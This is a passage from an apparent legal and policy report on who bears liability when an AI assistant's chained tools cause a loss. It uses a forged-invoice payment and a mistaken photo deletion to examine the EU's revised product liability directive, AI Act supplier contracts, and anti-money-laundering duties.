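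The Ninth Circuit's reasoning does not obviously help OpenAI against LASST, which relies on the same California statute in its claim over the Hugging Face break-in. If an agent is only a tool, somebody must be using it, and the obvious candidate is OpenAI, because nobody outside the company had asked the agents involved in the break-in to do anything.

Most tool providers can refuse an agent without a court order. Amazon had difficulty doing so because Perplexity's Assistant used the same web pages as a human customer. A payment company that issues credentials to agents can withhold them, or issue them only to assistants that ask the user to approve a new account. A company with that power will find it harder to deny that it had any influence over the agents it served.

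Companies can also abuse the power to refuse. Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore, and one technical block can protect both its customers' security and its advertising. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model the choice as a bargain between a user, an agent company and a platform:

- If the platform can refuse any agent, it can wait until the others have invested in making the agent work and then demand a share of the gains. They expect this, so they invest too little.
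- If users have an unrestricted right to send agents, the agent company spends too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm.
- Under the compromise that Zhang and Xu prefer, the platform must admit certified agents and may refuse the rest. To qualify, an agent needs the user's permission, which she can withdraw, and has to keep auditable records, respect rate limits and take no more data than necessary.

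The simulations support certification, but they use numbers chosen to illustrate the model rather than estimated from a real dispute. The requirements also deal mainly with access, so Dana's assistant could have met every one of them and still paid the forged invoice.

### Reporting a combination that lasted seconds

European hosts have to act once somebody tells them about a problem. For Dana's payment, there was nothing to report in time. The mail, registry and payment tools came together for a few seconds, and by the time anyone knew that something was wrong the money had gone. The combination had no web address to put in a notice either. Each company could have received a report only about its own part:

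| Recipient | What someone could report | Would it stop the next fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail company | The forged message and the account that sent it | Only until the fraudster uses another address |
| Registry company | Nothing, since its answer was true | No |
| Payment company | The account that received the money | Only until the fraudster opens another |
| System provider | The assistant accepts changed bank details if the company is registered | Yes, if the provider corrects it |

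Repeat frauds are different because a report can prevent later losses. Suppose the fraudster tricks two users of the same assistant every day for 20 days, and each loses $50,000, for a total of $2 million. On day 6, the first victims discover the fraud when their builders ask for the money, and they report the fraudster's account. If the payment company blocks the account that evening, the fraudster has taken $600,000, and the report has prevented the other $1.4 million in losses.

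If the fraudster switches to a new account every three days, the same report saves nothing, because he stopped using the first account on day 3. Every later report about an account also comes too late. But a report to the system provider on day 6 would still save the $1.4 million if the provider made the assistant ask for approval whenever bank details change, because that check applies whichever account the fraudster uses.

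Notice-based duties would therefore help most if they applied to the system provider and covered patterns of behaviour. Article 16 concerns illegal content at a particular location, so it does not cover complaints about how a product works, such as "Your assistant trusts registered companies too much". In the United States, *Zeran* and *Cox* show that a company can receive warnings and still escape liability, but neither decision covers carelessness in running its own payment service or agent. In a case about such carelessness, a warning would count heavily against the company, because it could no longer call the next loss unforeseeable.

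The first victims would get nothing from such a duty, and Dana may be one of them. She may also be unable to describe the pattern, because she knows only that her money went to the wrong account. The system provider receives complaints from many users, so it is more likely to see the pattern.

A dishonest competitor could also report the builder's real account as fraudulent, and a payment company that blocked every reported account would stop him from getting paid. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones, but this does little against someone who needs to send only one. If the company instead held large payments temporarily while it checked the report, the builder would get his money a few days late.

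## Product liability: the EU's revised directive and the AI Act's supplier contracts

Angela Bolger, whose laptop battery exploded, could sue Amazon under strict product liability, without proving that the company had been careless. The EU has had a similar rule for manufacturers since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly covers software. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither law until a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

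A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments have been slow to pass them. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia closest to adoption, and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

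### Which losses count

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and Article 6 limits them to three kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes recitals, which explain its articles and help courts interpret them. The recitals give "pure economic loss" as an example of harm that does not trigger liability by itself, so Dana cannot claim for her $50,000. Her builder has no claim either. PocketOS has no claim for two reasons, because it is a company and because its data were for business.

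Suppose that Dana lives in an EU country where the new rules apply and asks her assistant to free space in her online photo collection. The assistant calls a tool that finds duplicates by comparing file names, as its documentation explains. Dana's old and new phones both numbered their pictures from 1, so thousands of different photographs have matching file names. The assistant then uses the storage company's tool to permanently delete the "duplicates", which erases 4,000 family photographs. A specialist recovers 2,500 of them from her old phone for $3,000.

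Both tools worked as documented, as in the invoice example, but this time the directive covers the kind of loss involved. Dana could claim the $3,000, because the recitals include the cost of restoring data. If she had a free backup, she would have no financial loss to claim. If she had also used some of the photographs for work, she could not claim for those. National law determines whether she could recover anything for the sentimental value of the 1,500 lost pictures.

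Under the directive, the assistant's maker would owe Dana $3,000 for mishandling her photographs but nothing for mishandling the $50,000 payment, which seems hard to justify. The directive leaves other kinds of liability in place, so Dana could still bring a contract or negligence claim over the payment.

### A product made of other companies' services

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's laptop or a company's servers. This avoids the American dispute over whether software is a product or a service. A company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. But information is not a product, so a reader can't bring a product liability claim over a mistake in an e-book.

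A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, a court must consider, among other things, how the product might foreseeably be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. So Dana does not have to find a fault in either tool. She can argue that an assistant is unsafe if it permanently deletes thousands of files based on their names. A warning in the terms of use would not necessarily protect the system provider from liability because, according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

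The directive also covers a product's components, which include "related services". These are digital services that a product needs for at least one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. If a defective component is within the control of the product's manufacturer, both that manufacturer and the component's manufacturer are liable for the damage the component causes. The product's manufacturer has control if it connects the component, or authorises or consents to someone else connecting it.

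### Does a system provider control the tools its agent picks?

Suppose instead that the duplicate finder has a bug and lists photographs that have no duplicates. The assistant takes proper care by showing Dana a sample, which happens to look right, and she approves the deletion. The tool is defective, but the assistant may not be. If the tool's maker has disappeared, Dana can claim from the system provider only if the tool was a component within the provider's control.

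For a tool that the agent picked while it was running, Dana could rely on the definition in Article 4, under which a manufacturer has control when it "performs" the connection. The system provider wrote the software that found the duplicate finder, chose it and sent it her files. No outsider made the connection, so the provider's consent should not matter. She could also point out that the provider can update the assistant at any time, including to block a bad tool.

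An example in the recitals helps her. A manufacturer advertises a television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The manufacturer is still liable for defects in the app. By analogy, if the system provider advertises an assistant that tidies photo collections, it presents that ability as part of its product even if another company supplies it.

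The provider has a good reply in another recital, under which a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by:

- making it technically possible;
- recommending certain brands;
- failing to forbid it.

A provider that supports the Model Context Protocol makes it technically possible to connect thousands of tools, and it may never have heard of the one at issue. The directive's recitals also exclude internet access from related services because a manufacturer cannot control it, and the provider could compare an open directory of tools to the internet.

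It could also argue, more narrowly, that the duplicate finder is not a related service. A related service is one whose absence would stop the product from performing a function, and if the directory lists 50 duplicate finders, the assistant can perform that function without any one of them. But this argument probably fails, because a component can be "any item", so the duplicate finder, which is itself software, could be a component without being a related service.

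The wording seems to favour Dana slightly. The recital about technical possibility explains when a manufacturer has *consented* to a connection, and consent matters only when somebody else makes it. Still, a court might hesitate to accept a reading that could make the maker of a web browser answerable for every website its software opens. No court has had the chance to decide, and the answer will probably depend on how the tool reached the assistant:

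| How the tool reached the assistant | Is it within the system provider's control? |
|---|---|
| The provider built it in | Yes |
| The agent picked it from a list the provider had approved | Very probably, since approving a tool for the agent's use looks like authorising the connection |
| The agent picked it from an open directory | Arguable both ways |
| Dana found it and connected it herself | Probably not, unless the provider presented it as part of the assistant |

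This gives providers an incentive not to vet tools, because a provider that approves specific tools takes on liability for them, while one that lets its agent use any tool may avoid it. Article 7 reduces this incentive, because an assistant that gives unknown tools access to a customer's files may be defective for that reason alone.

### Whom Dana can sue

Under Article 8, Dana's main possible defendants are the system provider, as manufacturer of the assistant, and the makers of any defective components. Those makers could include the model developer, since its model is a component of the assistant.

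Component makers have a defence that will matter in many agent cases, because they are not liable if the defect in the finished product results from that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. In the version where both tools work as documented, the maker of the duplicate finder can argue that it promised only to compare names, and that the system provider designed an assistant that treats a matching name as a reason to delete. The model developer can argue that the provider left out an approval step. These arguments would often leave the system provider as the only liable company, making it easier for Dana to decide whom to sue.

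If a manufacturer is outside the EU, Dana can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. If there is neither, the directive makes companies that store, pack and send goods liable, but a tool delivered over the internet doesn't need such a company. A distributor is liable only if nobody higher up the chain in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of Dana's request. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product, so a plain directory of tools would usually not be liable.

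Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a duplicate finder on GitHub would therefore owe Dana nothing. But a system provider that builds the hobbyist's code into a commercial assistant is liable for the code's defects and cannot recover the money from the hobbyist under the directive. If the agent instead picked the free tool from a directory, Dana's claim over the tool's bug would depend entirely on the disputed question of control.

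### Getting the evidence

Dana still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She cannot inspect how the assistant works, so once she has made her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand. Judges can restrict who sees trade secrets.

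Article 10 then lets the court presume that the product was defective in these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a product that lacks a log the law requires.
- It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and Dana shows that a defect is likely.

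The last presumption can also cover the causal link, and it was written with AI in mind. The recitals mention machine learning and say that a claimant should not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows such wording.

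Because the assistant counts as one product, Dana doesn't need to know whether the model's training or the system provider's instructions caused the mistake. In a negligence claim, she might have had to prove which company had been careless. Under product liability, the companies can argue about who was responsible after one of them has paid her.

The disclosure rules work less well for a chain of companies, because Article 9 lets each side in a case seek evidence only from the other. The directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. If Dana sues only the system provider, she can't use Article 9 to obtain the storage company's record of what the assistant asked it to delete. She could also sue the storage company, but she would first need a plausible claim against it.

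A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts measure this against the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. The defence would fail for Dana's photographs, because it is common knowledge that two pictures can share a name. A system provider would have a better chance if its model did something that no researcher had seen before. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, and it isn't obvious how a court would reconcile this with the defence. The directive allows countries to exclude the defence, and Finland will continue to do so.

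### Who bears the loss in the end

If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so Dana can collect her $3,000 from any of them. Under Article 15, a contract cannot limit what a company owes the victim, so a $120 cap in the assistant's terms would have no effect. Under Article 13, a company still owes the full amount when an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in the product, helped cause the damage. A Texas jury, by contrast, can assign part of the fault to a criminal who will never pay. Dana's own carelessness can reduce her claim under the directive.

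The company that pays can then seek recourse from the others under national law, but a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract to waive this right against that company. A company counts as small if it had fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets when the software came onto the market.

Suppose the duplicate finder was made by a company with eight employees, its bug costs 1,000 users $3,000 each, and the tool was within the system provider's control. The system provider pays the users $3 million. If it waived its right to claim against the tool's maker, it bears the whole sum. If the agent picked the tool from a directory, the two companies have no contract and so no waiver, and the provider can claim against the maker. A company that small is unlikely to have $3 million. The system provider would bear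 most of the loss either way, but without the waiver the small company could also go bankrupt.

The recitals justify the exception as a way to support innovation by small software companies. It seems reasonable, since victims lose nothing by it and the larger company can choose whose software to build in. But small companies can't rely on it when they need it most, which is when agents from companies they have never dealt with use their tools.

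### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered any loss that national law compensates, so it could have helped some victims of purely financial harm. If a claimant had shown that a company breached a relevant duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's behaviour, the court could have presumed that the breach caused that behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

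The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

Dana might have used the presumption to connect the missing approval step with her assistant's decision to pay the forged invoice. But the proposal changed how claimants prove fault without changing which losses they could recover, so she could still have lost in Germany, where the main negligence provision does not protect purely financial interests.

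### Component parts in American law

American courts apply the component-parts doctrine to products with several makers. The supplier of a non-defective component is not liable for a dangerous finished product unless the supplier played a substantial role in integrating the component into the product's design.

The rule can be hard on victims. In the 1980s a Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants using Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke down, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, but in 1996 a federal appeals court rejected their claims because DuPont had supplied a raw material with many safe uses and had not designed the implants.

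This approach requires an assembler that chose the parts and could test them together. Srinivasan objects that agents pick one another while a task is running. A court would have to decide whether a developer that never specified the parts had nevertheless assembled the product.

The objection matters less for the tool providers. Whoever the assembler is, the company that made a sound duplicate finder did not help design Dana's assistant, so the doctrine should protect it much as the European defence does. It is less clear whether the system provider counts as the assembler. It designed the process that chose the duplicate finder and could have limited the choice, though it did not choose the tool itself. Treating it as the assembler seems fairer than concluding that there was none.

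*Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) gives some support for this. Manufacturers had sold the US Navy equipment such as pumps and turbines, and the Navy later added asbestos parts that the equipment needed to work. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part that is likely to make the combination dangerous and users are unlikely to realise the danger. An assistant also needs other companies' tools to do much of its work. But the decision covers only a duty to warn in maritime cases. The sailors had also become ill, whereas Dana's $50,000 is a financial loss, so the economic loss rule would still be an obstacle to recovering it.

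### Contracts with suppliers under the AI Act

Product liability applies after something has gone wrong, while the EU's AI Act is meant to make companies share information beforehand. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system needs a written agreement with every company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that providers that rely on other companies' inputs could not otherwise be sure of complying.

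The European Commission's *Article 25* exempts suppliers that publish a tool or component under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Recital 89* encourages, but does not require, the exempt developers to publish documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits.

The rule does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the obligations. Article 25 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The same regulation made breaches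 of Article 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

An agent that screens job applicants might call outside tools to check degrees and transcribe interviews. Its provider will need an agreement with each tool's supplier, unless the open-source exception applies. The agent cannot negotiate an agreement in the seconds before it calls a new tool. Suppliers could publish standard terms for the agent's software to accept automatically, but those terms may not cover what this provider needs to know. The safe course is to restrict the agent to suppliers that have already signed.

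That would make the chain of companies known in advance. It would also affect the argument about control, because a provider that has signed a contract for a tool can hardly deny under the product liability directive that it authorised the connection. For this agent, that may make no practical difference, since the directive does not cover discrimination alone.

Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts can close the gaps in what companies know about an AI system, because suppliers want to keep information confidential and customers may not know what to ask for. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises parts of the Act, may publish voluntary model terms, which could help customers decide what to request. Article 25(4) also does not require the contracts to settle who pays a victim.

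Dana's assistant probably falls outside these rules, because paying a builder and tidying photographs are not on the high-risk list. An employer that turned the same assistant into a tool for screening applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The assistant's original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. It can avoid those duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and most providers of general assistants will have good reason to do so.

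## Anti-money-laundering duties: what each firm in a chain must check and report

Anti-money-laundering law puts duties directly on each financial firm, whether or not it has a contract with the other firms that handle the same money, whereas the AI Act leaves companies to exchange information by contract. These direct duties are needed because launderers split one scheme across several banks so that each bank sees only a piece that looks harmless.

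Suppose the fraudster who received Dana's $50,000 wants to hide where it came from:

1. The money arrives at Bank A, in an account he opened for a newly registered building company.
2. Within an hour, he sends $10,000 to each of five people at five other banks, who have lent him their accounts for a fee.
3. They buy cryptocurrency with the money and send it to him.

Bank A sees a building company receive a customer's payment and pay five people who could be subcontractors. Each of the other banks sees one person receive $10,000. The pattern is obvious only to someone who can see all six accounts. In a statement that Caproasia reproduces, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, says criminals exploit such "information silos" by using accounts at several banks. The EU lets firms share information for a similar reason, because sharing can help detect laundering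 "taking place across more than one service provider", as quoted in Deloitte's *Article 75*.

Each company involved in an agent's task also sees only part of it, but banks are looking for criminals among their own customers. Dana's registry and payment companies were serving Dana and her assistant, neither of whom had committed a crime. The fraudster was a customer of Bank A, which the assistant never dealt with.

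### Checks on customers and on other banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, publishes 40 Recommendations against financial crime. Countries write these non-binding standards into their own laws, and the FATF inspects the results. American banks' main duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

Recommendation 10 requires customer due diligence. A bank must:

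- identify a new customer and verify the identity with reliable documents or data;
- find out who really owns or controls a corporate customer;
- understand what the customer wants the account for;
- keep checking whether the customer's transactions fit that purpose.

If the bank cannot complete the initial checks, it should turn the customer away and consider reporting them. Bank A should therefore have found out who really owned the building company. But the fraudster could have paid somebody to pose as the owner, and receiving $50,000 looks normal for a builder.

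Recommendation 13 covers correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and make payments for those banks' customers. A correspondent must learn about the other bank's business and reputation, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from senior managers before opening the account. Section 312 of the PATRIOT Act imposes similar duties on American banks that serve foreign ones. But the FATF clarified in its 2016 guidance that a correspondent does not normally have to identify every customer of the other bank.

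Of these duties, the correspondent bank's is the closest to an agent's chain of services. Dana's payment company is like the correspondent bank, the assistant's maker is like the other bank, and Dana is like that bank's customer. On this model, the payment company would have to ask about the assistant's safeguards before accepting payments from it, but would not have to investigate Dana.

### Information that travels with a payment

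Recommendation 16, often called the travel rule, requires details of the sender and recipient to stay with a payment from one bank to the next. American rules apply it to transfers of $3,000 or more. FATF (2025) revised the Recommendation in June, partly because technology companies now do work that banks used to do. For cross-border payments between individuals above $1,000 or €1,000, the standard information will include a name, address and date of birth. The revision also clarifies which firm must put the information in the payment message and keep it unchanged.

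Financial firms will also have to use tools that protect against fraud and error, such as checks on the recipient's bank details. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026) describes "alignment checks" for detecting misdirected payments. Countries have until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect, and FATF (2026) was still consulting on guidance in June.

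If Dana's payment crossed a border, the payment message would contain the builder's name and the fraudster's account number. A check would show the mismatch, unless the fraudster had chosen a similar company name. A payment company could then no longer switch off its name check just to save time.

The revised rule would not require anyone to tell the payment company where the account number came from. The FATF treats the payment chain as starting with the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction. The invoice, the registry's answer and the assistant's reasoning come earlier, so none of them has to be sent with the payment. A travel rule for agents would have to start with Dana's request to her assistant, and it would need a way to identify agents and record handoffs.

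### Relying on somebody else's check

Under Recommendation 17, a bank may rely on another regulated firm to identify a customer, but the bank remains responsible if the check was inadequate. It must obtain the identity information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. The rule does not allow the bank to leave ongoing transaction checks to the other firm.

American regulators are more lenient. When they adopted the customer identification rules in 2003, they said that a bank would not be responsible for another firm's failure to check customers properly if the bank's reliance on that firm had been reasonable. The other firm must be subject to anti-money-laundering rules and a federal regulator, and must certify every year that it does the checks.

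The FATF's version seems better for agents because it gives no company a reason to assume that another has checked, though the American version is fairer to a firm that chose its partner carefully. Neither version would let Dana's payment company rely on the assistant's maker today unless the maker were a supervised business.

### Suspicious activity reports

Recommendation 20 requires a firm to report promptly if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that money comes from crime. In the United States, banks report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. They normally have 30 days to file after first detecting grounds for suspicion, so a report on Dana's payment could arrive long after the fraudster had spent the money.

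Recommendation 21 protects a firm that reports in good faith from liability for revealing confidential information, even if its customer turns out to be innocent. It also forbids the firm from telling the customer about the report, since a criminal who knew of it could move the money or destroy evidence.

The secrecy also affects victims who sue a bank. American courts do not let them see the bank's suspicious activity reports, though they can ask for ordinary transaction records. If Bank A had reported the fraudster a week before Dana paid him, she would probably never find out, even though the report might have been her best evidence that the bank could foresee the fraud.

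### How firms pool what they see

Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act lets American financial firms share information voluntarily and offers them a safe harbour. Under guidance FinCEN issued in June 2026, a firm may share information if it suspects fraud, even if it cannot identify any laundered proceeds. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) explains that firms may share in real time, even if they have no reason to think the information concerns one of the recipient's customers, and may use it to file a joint report. The U.S. Treasury's list of warning signs that firms may pass on includes a newly added payee followed by a large transfer, which describes Dana's payment.

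Firms cannot be sure that the safe harbour would protect them. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a former official at a federal bank regulator, who argues that the statute covers laundering rather than fraud and that no court has tested FinCEN's reading. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

Firms share more information under Section 314(b) than they used to, but still not much. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 7,200 registered firms, up from about 6,100 in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). Suspicious activity reports that mentioned Section 314(b) rose from 48,223 to about 65,500, which was 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports. The number of firms filing reports that mentioned it stayed at about 1,690, so most of the newly registered firms do not seem to have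 filed any.

In Singapore, six large banks use a platform called COSMIC, which MAS launched in April 2024. A bank can share information about a customer whose warning signs pass set thresholds, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). COSMIC covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary scams are not on that list, although the FATF considers fraud Singapore's most prominent laundering threat. COSMIC might still cover Dana's fraudster because he used a company.

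*S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) reports that in its first year COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and helped detect two suspicious networks. Neither number shows how many honest customers lost an account. In *On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill*, Perera told Singapore's parliament that the six participating banks have the least to lose from turning customers away. He thought smaller private and offshore banks might gain more from sharing information and contribute more insight. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS plans to extend COSMIC to more banks and risks within two years, while trying to avoid cutting customers off unduly.

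Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), lets firms form partnerships to share information about customers, transactions and suspicions. To prevent hasty account closures, a firm may not refuse or drop a customer because of a partner's information without first assessing that information. Each firm remains responsible for its own compliance, and supervisors must check a partnership's arrangements before it starts work. The rule applies from 10 July 2027, and the EDPB, the EU's data protection board, is preparing guidelines with the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority.

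These schemes are mainly for financial firms and authorities. Dana's payment company could use Section 314(b) to warn Bank A about the account, but the section's protection would not cover a warning to the assistant's maker, the company that could correct how the assistant handles changed bank details.

### TD Bank and the cost of not looking

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts, and one of them gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Senior managers had tried to keep the budget for anti-money-laundering controls flat while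 the bank grew.

FinCEN's share of the penalty was $1.3 billion, nearly all the civil penalties it imposed that fiscal year. FinCEN could fine TD for inadequate controls without identifying a victim, showing that TD owed that person a duty of care, or proving that a particular lapse caused a particular loss. Dana's negligence claims may fail on those points.

Singapore has imposed much smaller penalties. After police seized about S$3 billion in assets in one case, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) fined nine firms a total of S$27.45 million, less than 1% of the value seized. Eight of them had failed to properly review transactions that their own systems had flagged (MAS, 2025). FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) found that sanctions remained infrequent and did not match the risks.

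### What 4.8 million reports achieve

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Investigators directly follow up on only a small share of these reports. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them, found that 4% of suspicious activity reports at the median bank led to a follow-up from law enforcement.

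That figure leaves out investigators who search the reports without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the American tax authority, searched the data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report from a bank or other business (IRS 2026). They usually seem to use the reports to learn more about somebody they already suspect.

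Singapore also relies on victims to start investigations. It opened more than 11,000 laundering investigations in five years, almost all because somebody complained of an online fraud. The reports can also help, as in its S$3 billion case, where police used financial intelligence to detect a complex scheme run by foreigners. That case made up 47% of the value Singapore seized from 2020 to 2024.

Estimates of how much criminal money governments seize are very low:

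- The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), put the worldwide share at less than 1% of laundered money, and probably about 0.2%.
- Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that EU authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.
- Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses over a hundred times what governments recover.

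Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But even if all three were several times too low, seizures would still be small.

The 19 banks in the lobby's survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance in a year. LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools, put the cost for all financial institutions in the United States and Canada at $61 billion in 2023. The burden is heavier for small firms. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) studied 11 banks and found that compliance made up about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but less than 1% at each of the three largest.

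Some people lose access to banking because of anti-money-laundering rules. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls, which is partly what the rules intend, but honest people there also need to send and receive money.

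#### When banks cry wolf

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts offers an explanation for the large number of reports. A bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious. If the fine for missing a launderer is very large, the bank protects itself by reporting nearly everything, and the reports no longer help the government decide which transactions to investigate.

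In a simplified version, let *c* be the cost of filing a report, *F* the fine for failing to report a launderer, and *p* the chance that a transaction is laundering and that the authorities later find out. The expected fine for not reporting a transaction is *p* × *F*, so the bank saves money by reporting every transaction for which *p* exceeds *c*/*F*. If a report costs $200 and the fine is $20,000, it reports transactions with more than a 1% chance of leading to a fine. If the fine is $1 million, it reports anything above 0.02%.

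Suppose the smaller fine produces 500 reports, 50 of them about real launderers, and investigators can look into 100. Choosing at random, they would find about 10 launderers. If the larger fine produces 20,000 reports, 80 of them about real launderers, the same investigators would probably find none. Takáts therefore suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $1,800 would raise the bank's threshold under the larger fine to 0.2%.

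Investigators can search for a name or use software to rank the reports, so extra reports do less damage than in the model, which assumes that investigators choose at random. TD's penalty may still be consistent with the theory, because a regulator can punish a bank heavily for failing to monitor its transactions and lightly for misjudging a doubtful one.

#### Do seizures measure the right thing?

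Defenders of the system say that it deters crime in ways that seizures do not measure. A fraudster who never gets a bank account leaves no money to seize, and one who has to pay five people to use their accounts keeps less of what he steals.

This is a good reason not to call the system useless, but it is not evidence that deterrence is large. Ferwerda (2009), in *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering*, tried to measure deterrence by comparing countries and found less crime where international cooperation against laundering was better. But countries that cooperate well may differ in other ways that reduce crime.

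Defenders also cite IRS cases that used the reports, which ended in conviction 98% of the time and produced more than $450 million in forfeitures over three years. Investigators had begun most of those cases for other reasons, so they might have won many of them without the reports.

### What the duties would mean for tool providers

A bank's customer is whoever holds the account. For a tool provider, the nearest equivalent is whoever holds the credential, which may be the assistant's maker or the user. Here is how the duties might apply if Dana's assistant used its maker's credential:

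| Duty | Equivalent for a tool provider | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | Identify the credential holder and ask what its agent will do | The payment company learns who makes the assistant and that it pays invoices |
| Correspondent banking | Check the assistant's safeguards before serving its users | The payment company learns that there is no approval step |
| Travel rule | Receive the source of important data with each request | The payment company sees that the account number came from an email |
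| Reliance | Accept the maker's identity checks on users but remain responsible | The payment company answers to its regulator if "Dana" is really a thief |
| Suspicious activity reports | Report unusual patterns | The payment company reports that the assistant keeps paying new accounts that turn out to be fraudulent |

Checking the safeguards and checking where the account number came from would help Dana most, because either check could stop the payment. Identifying her would achieve little, since she is honest. The registry company could carry out all of these checks perfectly and still find nothing it has to report.

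Deciding what counts as suspicious is difficult even for the payment company. Suppose agents make a million large payments to new payees in a year and 500 go to fraudsters. A filter catches 400 of these but also flags 2% of the honest payments, or nearly 20,000. About one flag in 51 would be correct. The filter could still be useful if each flag made the assistant ask its user for approval, which takes a minute. If each flag became a report to the government, tool providers would soon be filing so many false reports that the true ones would be easy to miss, too.

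A mail or registry company would also have no obvious agency to report to. FinCEN handles financial crime, and it is not clear which agency could use a report that an assistant misunderstands invoices. The assistant's maker could use it, but rules copied from banking would forbid the payment company from telling the maker, because the maker is its customer. That secrecy makes sense when the customer may be a criminal, but when the problem is a badly designed agent, the tool provider should warn the maker at once.

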